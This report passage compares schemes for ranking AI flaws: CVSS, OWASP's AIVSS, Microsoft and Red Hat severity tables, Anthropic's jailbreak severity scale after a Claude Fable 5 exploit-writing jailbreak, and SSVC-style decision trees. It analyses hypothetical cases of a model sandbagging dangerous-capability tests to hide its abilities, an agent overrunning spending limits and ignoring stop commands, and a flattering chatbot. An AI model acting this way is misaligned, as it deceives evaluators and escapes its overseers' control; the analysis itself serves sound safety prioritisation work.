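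Three AI systems (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI) rated the attacks. The researchers averaged the three answers to each question, rounded the result to the nearest whole unit, and checked the systems' reasoning themselves. They then measured how much the answers varied between attacks, using the standard deviation divided by the mean for numerical ratings and entropy for verbal answers. Entropy is zero when every attack gets the same answer.

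The scores varied very little across attacks. Questions with a fixed list of narrow answers, like those in CVSS, did little to distinguish between them, while broader questions did somewhat better. This is a problem for ranking because a question that gets the same answer for every attack can't affect the order.

But the amount of variation doesn't show whether the scores are right, since random scores also vary. The method may also have removed some of the differences. If the three systems rate one attack 2, 5 and 8 and another 5, 5 and 5, both attacks get a 5. The study didn't measure the damage each attack does, so it couldn't test whether any scheme put the worst attacks first.

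To check the systems doing the rating, Mansour Bahar and Wazan had them score nine older software flaws that already had published ratings. The CVSS answers matched the published ones completely for seven flaws, but the SSVC answers matched for only one. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to changes since the original ratings, such as attackers losing interest in a flaw. The CVSS result is weak evidence of the systems' accuracy, because the flaws dated from 2014 to 2019 and the systems may have seen the published scores in training.

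### OWASP's score for agents

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) keeps CVSS and adds points for what an agent can do. Version 0.8 dates from 19 March 2026 (Huang, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, 2026) and was still current in July (Resilient Cyber, *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, 2026).

OWASP reasons that the same flaw does more damage in a more capable system. If an attacker can send commands to a database through a passive reporting tool, that is dangerous. It is worse if the tool is an agent that can read the data, interpret it and email it to a competitor by itself. The calculation has two steps:

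- Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor total / 10) × threat multiplier
- AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The CVSS score has to come from version 4.0. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has published a working demonstration, and 0.5 if no exploit is known. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or no safeguards, 0.83 for partial safeguards, and 0.67 for strong, validated ones.

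The factor total is the sum of ten ratings, each 0, 0.5 or 1. In one of OWASP's worked examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running online assistant through conversation, and the assistant starts giving inaccurate results. These are its ratings:

| Factor | What earns a full point | Rating in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in production or critical systems without human approval | 0.5 |
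| Tools | Has broad tools with high authority | 0 |
| Language | Plain-language prompts directly drive its planning and tools | 1 |
| Context | Broad signals from its surroundings drive its decisions | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Varies widely in what it does, with weak guardrails | 1 |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 1 |
| Persistence | Keeps memories from one session to the next | 1 |
| Identity | Can take on other roles or permissions while running | 0 |
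| Multi-agent | Takes part in complex coordination with other agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | Can alter its tools or control flow, or write and run code | 1 |

The total is 6.5 and the flaw's CVSS score is 2.1, so the uplift is (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97, or 4.98. With no safeguards, the AIVSS score is 7.1, which is high, although the CVSS score is low.

That result depends on generous ratings. Under OWASP's definitions, an agent that can only update its prompts or configuration gets 0.5 for self-modification, and nothing in the example suggests that the assistant can rewrite its tools or run code. A rating of 0.5 lowers the score to 6.7, which is medium. The assistant also has no tools, so its language rating should arguably be 0.5 too, which would lower the score to 6.3. Raters who disagree by half a point on one factor can therefore put the same flaw in different severity bands.

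The formula also clusters scores near the top of the scale. OWASP's ten worked examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4, covering all four severity bands. Their AIVSS scores run from 7.1 to 10.0, with three rated high and seven critical. OWASP advises treating scores in the same band as equivalent, so a team following this advice would sort the examples into two groups instead of four.

The uplift reverses only one pair in the ten examples, although OWASP warns that it can considerably change the order of findings. An attack that spreads errors from agent to agent moves from 7.1 to 9.4 and overtakes an impersonation attack that moves from 7.4 to 9.3. If several flaws have the same factor total, threat multiplier and mitigation factor, which is likely when they are all in one agent, AIVSS ranks them in the same order as CVSS. In the extreme case, where an agent has full marks on every factor,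 the default multipliers give a flaw with a CVSS score of 0 a 9.7 and a flaw with a 10 a 10, so every flaw is rated critical.

Likelihood has little effect when the CVSS score is already high, because the threat multiplier applies only to the uplift. One example, in which an attacker takes over an agent with access to code-generation tools, scores 9.9 and would still score 9.7 if nobody knew how to exploit the flaw.

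Safeguards can lower a score by at most a third, to 0.67 of its original value, even if they prevent the harm almost completely. OWASP calls 0.67 a provisional value that its designers agreed on, and plans to adjust it as organizations report how well their safeguards work. It also tells users not to average scores, because the differences between them have no fixed meaning. But the formula subtracts and multiplies CVSS scores, which requires those differences to have a fixed meaning. The worked examples show how to do the calculation, but they aren't evidence that higher scores go with more damage.

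The most useful part of AIVSS may be its advice on repairs. When the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, OWASP recommends restricting the agent, for example by limiting its tools or shortening its memory, because patching the original flaw would achieve little. A developer can follow that advice by looking at the ten ratings, without calculating a score.

### Categories at Microsoft and Red Hat

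Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* extended the company's existing severity table to AI in August 2023, over a year before Mansour Bahar and Wazan's study. The current version lists types of attack and rates each by its consequences. Red Hat, which supplies AI models as well as Linux, has a shorter table with the same four levels: low, moderate, important and critical.

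| Problem | Microsoft | Red Hat |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker takes other users' data or acts on their behalf, and no user has to do anything | Critical | Critical, if easy to exploit |
| The same, but a user has to click on something | Important | Important |
| An attacker gets other users' confidential inputs out of the model | Important | Moderate |
| The model produces harmful content without a security breach | No severity rating | Not a security vulnerability |

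These tables avoid the arithmetic problems of AIVSS, and a reader can see why a flaw got its rating. Microsoft, for example, rates model theft as critical if the model is confidential, important if its classification is "general", and low if it is already public. The low rating makes sense because copying a public model gives the thief almost nothing new.

Severity labels aren't interchangeable between companies. Microsoft rates extracting other users' confidential inputs as "important", but the same attack seems to fall under Red Hat's "moderate" category, which covers stealing other users' data from the model. Red Hat gives its lowest rating to attacks that poison a model through fine-tuning so that it produces wrong or malicious data. That rating could be right for a model that recommends films but looks much too low for one that recommends drug doses, and a fixed category can't reflect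 the difference.

Neither table estimates how often a problem will occur. Red Hat doesn't change a rating even if someone releases a working exploit. Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, but its table doesn't rank flaws within a category. Both companies present the tables as guides to their own decisions, and neither offers evidence that the ratings match later losses. Raters would probably agree more often on these categories than on the CVSS questions because there is less to interpret, but this needs testing.

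Microsoft and Red Hat both separate security problems from content problems, and most misbehaviours fall under content. Microsoft decides only whether a content problem is in scope for investigation. Its content categories include false information intended to deceive, and content that encourages self-harm or behaviour that may lead to injury. Red Hat uses the term "AI safety" for unexpected behaviour that is outside the model's documented purpose and doesn't affect confidentiality, integrity or availability. It doesn't rate these problems on its security scale.

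### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A dispute in June 2026 showed how much can depend on the severity of one jailbreak. Resilient Cyber reports that Amazon researchers had allegedly found a way to get Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and write code that exploited them. On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access worldwide.

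Anthropic's own tests suggested that the jailbreak gave attackers very little. Several less capable models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could reproduce the demonstrations. The company described the case as borderline and as involving routine defensive work. It also trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous ones. The classifier stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases, which the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, confirmed. That figure covers only one known technique and is little evidence of how well the classifier would stop new ones.

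When Anthropic announced the model's return on 30 June, it also proposed a common scale for jailbreaks, which it has been drafting with companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They have good reason to want a ranking, since jailbreaks will continue. Resilient Cyber also reports that Apostol Vassilev of NIST proved in June that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt.

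### Anthropic's scale for jailbreaks

The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS) has five levels: informational (CJS-0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) and critical (4). It covers only jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. Anthropic leaves out fraud and scams, for example, as well as tricks that reveal a model's hidden instructions. A rater scores each jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What raises the score | What lowers it |
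|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output speeds up experts well beyond what existing tools allow | Attackers can already do the same with existing tools |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets, tasks or types of attack | It works on only one vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | It works within a prompt or two and needs little skill with language models | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
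| Discoverability | The technique is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter has kept it secret |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different skills. If a jailbreak produces attack code that impresses an expert hacker but requires a lot of practice with language models, it scores high on gain and low on ease. Gain also depends on the quality of the output. If a jailbroken model lists fifty supposed flaws and only two are real, the gain is smaller because the attacker still needs the expertise to find those two.

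If the capability gain is zero, the rater stops scoring and assigns CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the jailbreak is. Otherwise, the rater adds the four scores and converts the sum into a level. Without the zero rule, a well-known jailbreak that unlocks nothing useful would still get points for being well known.

CJS is closer to a rough measure of risk than to a pure rating of severity as this report uses the term. Gain and breadth mostly concern how much damage an attacker could do, while ease and discoverability affect how likely an attack is. Because it reflects both, CJS is more relevant than a CVSS base score to deciding what to fix first.

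Anthropic intends the levels to be exponential, with each "several times more serious than the last". Adding scores can suit such a scale if one point multiplies the risk by about the same amount on every axis, but the definitions don't ensure that a point of discoverability increases the risk as much as a point of capability gain.

The word "several" is also imprecise. If each level is three times as serious as the one below, a CJS-4 jailbreak is as serious as 27 at CJS-1. If each level is ten times as serious, it is as serious as 1,000. A team that could fix either one CJS-4 jailbreak or a hundred at CJS-1 would fix the hundred in the first case and the CJS-4 in the second. The team can use the scale to tell which of two jailbreaks is worse, but not to compare one severe jailbreak with many minor ones.

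### Log4Shell and a moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a widely used Java logging library that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, would have provided a large capability gain. If the same jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell today, the gain is zero because every scanner detects it, so the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 even though the model does exactly the same thing.

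This is sensible if the aim is to estimate the harm that a jailbreak adds, but it means a rating can go out of date even if the model does not change. A jailbreak becomes less severe when somebody releases a better public tool, and more severe when somebody publishes the technique. A developer who uses CJS to order a queue would have to redo the ratings regularly, whereas a CVSS base score is meant to stay fixed.

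The choice of baseline alone can determine a jailbreak's severity level. Anthropic's baseline includes comparable publicly deployed resources, which a company with many competitors can usually find. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could match the Fable 5 demonstrations, the jailbreak that led to a worldwide suspension would have been CJS-0. Measuring the gain against tools that predate all of those models would have given it a higher level.

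Measuring added harm one model at a time can also hide harm that several models make possible. Suppose attackers can get the same help from models at two companies. If each company treats the other's model as an existing tool, both jailbreaks score zero for added harm and neither gets fixed. Fixing one would not stop the attacks, but fixing both would. Somebody would have to assess the two jailbreaks together to notice this.

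### A level that can only go up

A reviewer may raise the level calculated from the axes but may not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: the jailbreak has already produced something dangerous by itself, such as a critical new flaw in widely used software; nobody can fix the jailbreak soon; or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another open finding.

A floor makes sense when missing a dangerous jailbreak does much more harm than overrating a harmless one, but it biases the ranking. Suppose the axes put 100 jailbreaks at the right level in 60 cases, one level too high in 20 and one level too low in 20. Reviewers who spot every mistake can raise the 20 that are too low, but the floor prevents them from lowering the 20 that are too high. Those 20 will then take attention away from more serious jailbreaks.

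Raising a jailbreak's severity level because a fix is far off causes a different problem. Attackers will have longer to use the jailbreak, so it may well do more harm in total. But a fix that takes ten times as long also removes less harm per hour of work, which is a reason to give it lower priority. Recording the time to a fix separately would let a developer use it to estimate both the total harm and the harm removed per hour of work.

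Anthropic describes CJS as an early draft and supports it with hypothetical and historical examples. The examples make the definitions clearer, but they can't show that independent raters would agree or that higher-rated jailbreaks lead to more attacks. Agreement would be fairly easy to study by giving the same jailbreak reports to several raters, as Wunder and colleagues did with CVSS. The link to attacks is much harder to study because attackers don't normally reveal which jailbreak they used.

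### Who decides how severe a jailbreak is

Outside researchers have complained that developers have too much control over this decision. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that developers listen to reports from FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models before release, but dispute how severe the problems are, set their own timetables for fixing them, and don't promise to act. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offer concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Anthropic has since opened a reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5.

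CJS could narrow these disputes. A researcher and a developer who disagree about a level can check which score they disagree on. If it is breadth, for example, they can run the technique on more targets. The floor also prevents a developer from accepting the four scores and then lowering the total. A developer can still give low scores from the start, though, and a zero for capability gain ends the process.

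Resilient Cyber argues that a scale run by the companies whose models it rates will lack credibility, and suggests OWASP as a suitable organization to run one. The argument is reasonable, though its author is a founding member of OWASP's AIVSS project. The article also points out that CJS doesn't account for where a model is deployed. The same jailbreak is a much bigger problem in an agent with access to a company's production systems than in a customer-service chatbot.

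The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has also proposed a CVSS-style system for rating jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026) reported on 10 November in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the system grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of the four CJS axes. With a shared scale, researchers wouldn't have to translate between each company's levels. The objection about independence would remain, since the Forum's members develop the models.

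### Findings A, B and C under each scheme

Anthropic didn't design CJS for findings A, B and C, and the scale doesn't fit them, but someone might use it for them anyway. Finding A, the chatbot that endorses mistaken plans, would be rated CJS-0 ("informational") because it gives a cyberattacker nothing. A manager who sees that label could easily conclude that the finding is harmless.

AIVSS is broader. OWASP includes "alignment" deficiencies among the causes of tool misuse, and one of its scenarios is a trading agent that misreads a prompt, makes unauthorized trades and ignores commands to stop. This scenario needs no attacker and closely resembles finding C, in which an agent continues past a limit. But the AIVSS calculation still begins with a CVSS score.

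If overspending is not among the losses CVSS covers, finding C has a CVSS score of 0. Suppose its agent gets full marks for autonomy, tools, language, context and non-determinism, and half marks for opacity and persistence. The factor total is 6, and the AIVSS score is 10 × 0.6 × 0.97, or 5.8. This score comes entirely from the description of the agent, so it would be the same whether the agent overspent by $10 or $100,000, and every harmless quirk of the same agent would also score 5.8.

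An analyst could get a different result by treating the overspending as a small loss of integrity. OWASP does this in its example of an agent with missing logs, which also has no attacker and gets a CVSS score of 5.3. With 5.3 as the starting score, finding C scores 8.0, so one debatable judgment moves it from medium to high.

For the chatbot in finding A, plausible ratings are a full point for non-determinism and half a point each for language, opacity and persistence. These total 2.5 and give a score of 2.4. If the chatbot endorsed every bad plan in exactly the same way, its non-determinism rating would be 0 and its score would fall to 1.5. The formula therefore gives a lower score to a chatbot that misbehaves every time, although unpredictability can make an attack on an agent harder to anticipate.

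Finding B, in which a model underperforms on a dangerous-capability test, scores 1.9 if the model only answers questions and keeps no memory. The score would be higher if the test gave the model hacking tools, although the harm depends on what the developer does with the test result.

| Scheme | A: endorses mistaken plans | B: underperforms on a test | C: continues past a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
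| AIVSS | 2.4 | 1.9 | 5.8 or 8.0 |
| Microsoft | No severity rating; some cases may be in scope as content | Not covered | Covered only if an attacker causes it |
| Red Hat | No severity rating | No severity rating | Unclear if data are lost; otherwise no severity rating |
| CJS | Outside its scope | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |

AIVSS ranks B last, although B had ten times the expected harm of A or C in the earlier example with invented numbers. Red Hat's entry for C is unclear because an agent that deletes records without any attacker fits neither of Red Hat's definitions. A vulnerability must be a weakness that someone can exploit, and a safety issue can't affect integrity or availability.

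Finding B could also undermine CJS, because raters measure capability gain by testing what the jailbroken model can do. If the model hides its hacking ability during the test, the rater scores capability gain as zero, stops there, and records the jailbreak as informational.

### What could carry over

The CJS idea of measuring harm against a baseline would be valuable for misbehaviours, provided the baseline is the repaired model. Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that finding A might do no harm on average compared with having no chatbot. If that were the baseline and no harm were found, a rule like the one in CJS would end the scoring there.

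A rule that stops at zero would also work for finding B if no decision depended on the test. The rater would have to be confident about that, since people may use a test result for decisions the test's authors never planned.

Breadth translates fairly directly. For finding C, it would be the number of kinds of limits the agent ignores. An agent that ignores only spending caps needs one external control on payments, while one that ignores every kind of limit probably needs retraining. OWASP's ratings for autonomy and tools are also relevant, but a developer could replace them with a more concrete measure, such as how much the agent can spend before a person has to approve a payment.

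Discoverability has no good equivalent, because nobody has to look for a misbehaviour that happens in ordinary use. A developer would have to replace it with the rate at which customers run into the problem, which none of these schemes include.

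## Ranking by decision rules instead of a single score

A team with a backlog needs to decide what to do about each finding and how soon. It can do this without a score by using a decision tree, in which the answers to a few questions lead to an action. US federal agencies now schedule their patches this way, and a developer could use a similar tree to prioritise finding B without knowing how often it happens. But people disagree about how to answer some of the questions, and most findings tend to end up in the same class.

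### How SSVC works

The best-known decision tree for software flaws is Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), developed at Carnegie Mellon University. Spring, Householder and colleagues present its second version in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (2021). They avoid numbers because they think vulnerability management lacks the data and the agreement on measurement needed to make numbers useful.

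The first step is to identify the decision-maker. A supplier decides how urgently to write a patch, a deployer how urgently to install it, and a coordinator whether to take on a report and whether to publish it. Each role has one or more decision trees. One organization can hold all three roles, according to CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?*, and the developer of a hosted model is usually both supplier and deployer.

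A deployer answers four questions:

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Exploitation: are attackers using the flaw? | none; public demonstration; active |
| Exposure: how easily can an attacker reach the system? | small; controlled; open |
| Utility: can attackers automate the attack, and how much does each target give them? | laborious; efficient; super effective |
| Impact: how badly could it hurt people or the organization's essential work? | low; medium; high; very high |

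Each of the 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 108 combinations of answers leads to one of four actions. "Defer" means doing nothing for now, and "scheduled" means waiting for regular maintenance. "Out-of-cycle" means acting at the next opportunity, with overtime if necessary. "Immediate" means putting everyone on the fix, even if normal operations have to stop.

The rules never assign "defer" to a flaw that attackers are already using. If there are no attacks and no public demonstration, only 1 of the 36 combinations leads to anything more urgent than "scheduled". Organizations can change the action at the end of any branch to suit their tolerance for risk, but Spring and colleagues advise them not to change the definitions of the questions, so that different teams can still compare their decisions.

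### Following a flaw through the tree

Spring and colleagues apply the tree to a real flaw in some Medtronic insulin pumps. An attacker could record a wireless command and replay it to make the pump deliver insulin. The deployer in their example is an invented hospital that gives the pumps to patients. They use version 1 of the tree, which had separate questions about mission and safety and none about utility.

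1. Exploitation: a search finds no attacks and no ready-made attack code, but recording and replaying traffic is a standard technique. The analyst chooses "public demonstration".
2. Exposure: an attacker nearly always has to be close to the patient, so the analyst chooses "small". Some patients control the pump through a phone app, which makes "controlled" arguable.
3. Mission: one of the hospital's essential functions would fail, but surgery and emergency care would continue.
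4. Safety: a severe error in dosing can kill within hours, though emergency treatment could plausibly prevent the death. This is "hazardous", the second-highest level.

The result for the pump flaw is "out-of-cycle", although its CVSS score is only 5.3. The result for a flaw in a business finance program with a score of 8.8 is "scheduled". The tree reverses their order largely because one of its criteria is the effect on people.

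The pump flaw would get a different result under version 2, because a public demonstration combined with small exposure leads to "scheduled" at most, whatever the utility and impact. The hospital would therefore wait for regular maintenance to fix the flaw, although nothing about the pump or the patients had changed.

The tree that CISA imposed on federal agencies in June 2026 is much smaller. It asks whether the flaw is on the KEV list of exploited vulnerabilities, whether the affected system is reachable from public networks, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether they gain partial or total control. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all 16 combinations. These four are for flaws that give total control:

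| On the KEV list | Publicly reachable | Attack can be automated | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Next major upgrade |
| No | No | Yes | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Yes | 3 days |
| Yes | No | Yes | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |

An agency that takes a vulnerable server off the internet can extend its patching deadline from 3 days to 60. If CISA then adds the flaw to the KEV list, the deadline returns to 3 days. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains that the deadlines are meant to change as the facts change. Agencies no longer have to prioritise by CVSS, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*.

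A decision tree can only take account of the facts its questions cover. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* points out that the guidance doesn't address flaws that attackers are already exploiting but CISA hasn't yet listed. The answer to the first question for such a flaw is "no", and its deadline could be 60 days.

### Consistency and agreement with other scores

Before publishing SSVC, its designers tested a draft on nine vulnerabilities. Six analysts rated each one twice, once as a supplier and once as a deployer. Spring and colleagues report agreement as Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters. A value of 1 again means perfect agreement.

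| What the analysts decided | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Exploitation | 0.81 |
| Technical impact | 0.68 |
| Exposure | 0.48 |
| Value to the supplier | 0.26 |
| Mission impact | 0.15 |
| Safety impact | 0.12 |
| Final action, as deployer | 0.30 |
| Final action, as supplier | 0.23 |

Analysts agreed well on exploitation, which they could mostly determine with a search, but poorly on how much harm would follow. On at least one flaw, two analysts acting as deployers chose actions two steps apart, such as "scheduled" and "immediate". Fleiss' kappa treats close answers as full disagreements, so it somewhat understates agreement on mission and safety. But five of the six analysts had helped write the method, and outsiders might agree less.

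The designers made about ten changes after the test, including replacing the question about value to the supplier, but didn't run the test again. CISA's 2026 tree leaves out mission and safety. That should make its results more consistent, but a flaw in an insulin pump could get the same deadline as one in a canteen menu.

Koscinski and colleagues showed how much the impact question matters by running their 600 Microsoft flaws through an earlier CISA tree three times, with impact set to low, medium and high. All 13 flaws on the KEV list reached "act", the most urgent category, when impact was high, but none did when it was low, and five fell into "track", the least urgent. These results aren't evidence that SSVC finds dangerous flaws, because KEV listing was one of the inputs.

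Agreement between SSVC and both CVSS and EPSS was close to zero, with kappas between −0.01 and 0.02. This isn't necessarily a fault, since the three systems serve different purposes. To find out which ranking is best, someone would have to compare the losses of organizations that followed each one.

Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, also found only weak correlations between SSVC and the other scores. They reconstructed the network behind the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid and assessed 659 vulnerability records from its systems. SSVC put 621 of them (94%) in "track" and only 2 in "act". This gives a short list of urgent work but doesn't rank the 621 records in "track" against each other.

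### An illustrative tree for misbehaviours

The following tree is an invented example to show how the method could work for AI models. It has four questions:

- Does the behaviour undermine the tests that the developer uses to judge the model?
- Can the harm be undone?
- Has the behaviour occurred in real use?
- Is exposure wide, meaning that many users could be affected or the model has powerful permissions?

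| Undermines tests | Harm can be undone | Occurred in real use | Exposure | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Either | Either | Either | Immediate |
| No | No | Yes | Wide | Immediate |
| No | No | Yes | Narrow | Next update |
| No | No | No | Wide | Next update |
| No | No | No | Narrow | Routine |
| No | Yes | Yes | Wide | Next update |
| No | Yes | Yes | Narrow | Routine |
| No | Yes | No | Wide | Routine |
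| No | Yes | No | Narrow | Watch |

Finding B, the model that underperforms on a dangerous-capability test, gets "immediate" at the first question, so the developer doesn't need to know how often the model underperforms. The immediate action is the precaution described earlier, which is to stop relying on the test and add strong safeguards.

B can then go through the tree again. The remaining harm is that the safeguards may block legitimate work. This affects many users, but the developer can reverse it, so the repair itself moves to "next update".

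Finding A, the chatbot that endorses mistaken plans, occurs in real use and affects many people. Its ranking depends on the answer to the second question. A gets "next update" if the question refers to the usual case, where the user can recover from the bad advice, but "immediate" if it refers to the worst case, where someone stops taking a vital medicine. The developer would have to specify the case in advance, or two raters could give different answers even if they agreed on the facts.

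Finding C, the agent that continues past a limit, has no single priority. If the agent works on copies of files, the harm is reversible and exposure is narrow, so C is "routine". If it controls irreversible payments, C is "immediate". Spring and colleagues recommend that deployers assess each fix separately for each installed system, and the same approach would help here. C would enter the queue once for each kind of deployment, and a cap on payments would lower its priority only for the agent that controls payments.

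### Thresholds that don't depend on frequency

The first row of the illustrative tree is an action threshold, a condition that triggers a response however rare the harm is. Frontier developers use such thresholds in their safety frameworks, the policies that set out when a model needs stronger safeguards or shouldn't be released. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two that developers typically apply in sequence. They first check whether a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm without additional safeguards. If it does, they check whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough to release the model or continue training it.

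These frameworks cover harms that could be enormous, fast and irreversible, such as an attack with a biological weapon. A developer has to act before it can measure how often such a harm occurs, because the first case could be catastrophic. The Forum also counts even an unlikely danger as credible if there is a plausible path to it.

A threshold can be too low, however. In the earlier example, strong safeguards block 20 units of work and prevent 1,000 units of harm if the model has the dangerous ability. They are worth adding if the chance that it has the ability is above 20/1,000, or 2%. If 50 models trigger a very cautious threshold, each with a 0.1% chance of having the ability, the safeguards would block 1,000 units of work and prevent an expected 50 units of harm.

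A low threshold also puts too many findings in the top class. If 30 findings are "immediate" and the team can work on only five, it needs another way to rank them. CJS has a similar problem because reviewers can raise a jailbreak's level but can't lower it.

Setting the threshold too high can be worse than setting it too low, because missing safeguards can do far more harm than unnecessary ones. Developers usually check capability thresholds by testing, so a model that sandbags, or hides its ability, may never trigger one. This is a good reason to treat evidence of sandbagging as a trigger in itself.

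Developers also have to choose a baseline to compare the model with. Some of the frameworks the Forum surveyed count only the risk a model adds to what is already available. The Forum warns that this can produce "risk creep", in which many small increases, each below the threshold, add up to a large one. A fixed baseline avoids this but may put a cautious developer at a disadvantage if competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

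### Ranking with intervals

A developer who prefers to rank by expected harm can still avoid false precision by giving each finding a range. Earlier, the point estimates were 0.01 units per use for A and C and 0.1 for B. These invented ranges are more candid about what the developer knows:

| Finding | Lowest plausible expected harm per use | Highest plausible expected harm per use |
|---|---|---|
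| A: endorses mistaken plans | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| C: continues past a limit | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| B: underperforms on a test | 0 | 3 |

A's range is narrow because the developer has plenty of conversations to study. For B, a monitor that catches 1% of cases found none in 10 million runs, so B could still occur in up to 3 in 100,000 runs. Multiplying that rate by 100,000 units of harm gives B's upper limit.

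One finding is certainly worse than another only if its lowest value is above the other's highest. No pair here meets that condition, and all six orders fit the ranges. Ranges can still settle easier cases. For example, a finding with a range of 0.0001 to 0.0005 would rank below both A and C.

Reducing each range to one number can make a finding's rank depend on how little the developer knows about it. The less the developer knows, the wider the range tends to be, so sorting by the highest values puts B first and sorting by the lowest values puts B last. The midpoint of B's range, 1.5, isn't a best estimate, because the upper limit of 3 is only the point above which the developer would probably have seen a case.

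The most useful result may therefore be learning that B needs better measurement. Suppose the developer plants known cases of sandbagging and finds that the monitor catches half of them instead of 1%. If real cases are as easy to catch as planted ones, the same 10 million clean runs would lower B's upper limit from 3 to 0.06, which would rule out B being thirty times as harmful as the worst estimate for C. At that detection rate, the developer would need 120 million clean runs to show that B belongs below A whatever A's true value.

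Whether to test the monitor before repairing B depends on how long the test takes. A one-week test is probably worth the delay if the repair takes ten weeks, but if both take ten weeks, it may be better to start the repair.

People often make ranges too narrow. If the true value for A could be 0.2, a comparison that uses an upper limit of 0.02 will look more certain than it is.

### Weights, ties and raters

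Critics of decision trees can fairly object that trees still weight their criteria. Below its first row, the illustrative tree only counts bad answers. Three lead to "immediate", two to "next update", one to "routine" and none to "watch". This is a sum with equal weights, so irreversible harm counts as much as wide exposure, and nothing in the table justifies that.

A team can change one row of a decision tree without affecting the others. For example, it could rate irreversible harm with wide exposure as "immediate" even before the behaviour has occurred in real use. If the ranking used a summed score instead, giving more points to irreversibility would change the scores of other findings too. Spring and colleagues found it easiest to discuss a tree as a numbered list, where someone can say "I'm unsure about row 16".

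They also measure how much each question matters by shuffling its answers at random and checking how much the results change. If shuffling makes no difference, the team can drop the question. This shows how much weight each question carries, but not whether that weight is right.

Large trees are harder to check. Spring and colleagues suggest that a tree with four actions may be too big once it has more than 60 combinations, yet their own deployer tree has 108. Ties are common because 69 of those combinations lead to the same action, "scheduled".

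Defenders of ties argue that CVSS scores are too inaccurate to separate flaws within a band, and that a team may as well do equally urgent work in whatever order is convenient. They are right that a difference of 0.1 points means almost nothing. But if rating errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, rating each finding once still puts two findings with a true gap of 1 point in the right order about three-quarters of the time, and treating them as tied discards that information.

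SSVC's decision trees also take work to apply. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) objects that someone must assess every flaw by hand, which is difficult for organizations with thousands of them. However, an organization can record a system's exposure and importance once and reuse those answers for every flaw in it. *Prompting the Priorities* (2025) argues that language models with well-structured prompts could answer SSVC's questions, but the models would still need information about each organization's systems.

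Disagreement between raters is the hardest of these problems to fix, because one disputed answer can change the action a decision tree leads to. Splitting a judgement into separate questions gives trees no special advantage, since CVSS does that too. Trees do better when people can look up the answers, as they can for most of CISA's questions.

### When a plain score works better

A score often works better for sorting many similar findings. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) tested OWASP's AIVSS on 25 threats to a protocol that lets AI agents make payments. Eight people answered the scoring questions independently, and 111 of their 120 ratings (92.5%) matched the original rater's severity band. This figure isn't corrected for chance, and AIVSS tends to put findings in its top bands, which makes agreement easier. Still, it suggests that people can apply a detailed score consistently when the threats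 all concern the same system.

Suppose a developer has 300 reports of agents exceeding spending caps. The illustrative tree might put them all in "next update". The developer can estimate the expected loss from each fault, since the harm is in dollars and the agents' records show how often it happens. Dividing that loss by the hours needed to fix the fault gives a complete ranking, in dollars per hour of work. SSVC can't produce this ranking because its designers considered a question about the cost of developing a fix and dropped it.

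The two methods work well together if the team sorts flaws by category first and uses the score only to rank them within each category. Blending the two into one number can let a high severity score outweigh a more urgent category. Hellsten and colleagues propose, as an untested heuristic, multiplying the CVSS score by a number for the SSVC category (1 for "act" and 0.8 for "attend", the next category down) and by 1 plus the EPSS probability. With equal EPSS probabilities, a flaw rated "attend" with a CVSS score of 9.8 would rank above one rated "act" with a score of 5.3. A hospital using this formula could postpone an urgent repair to an insulin pump because another flaw had a higher severity score.
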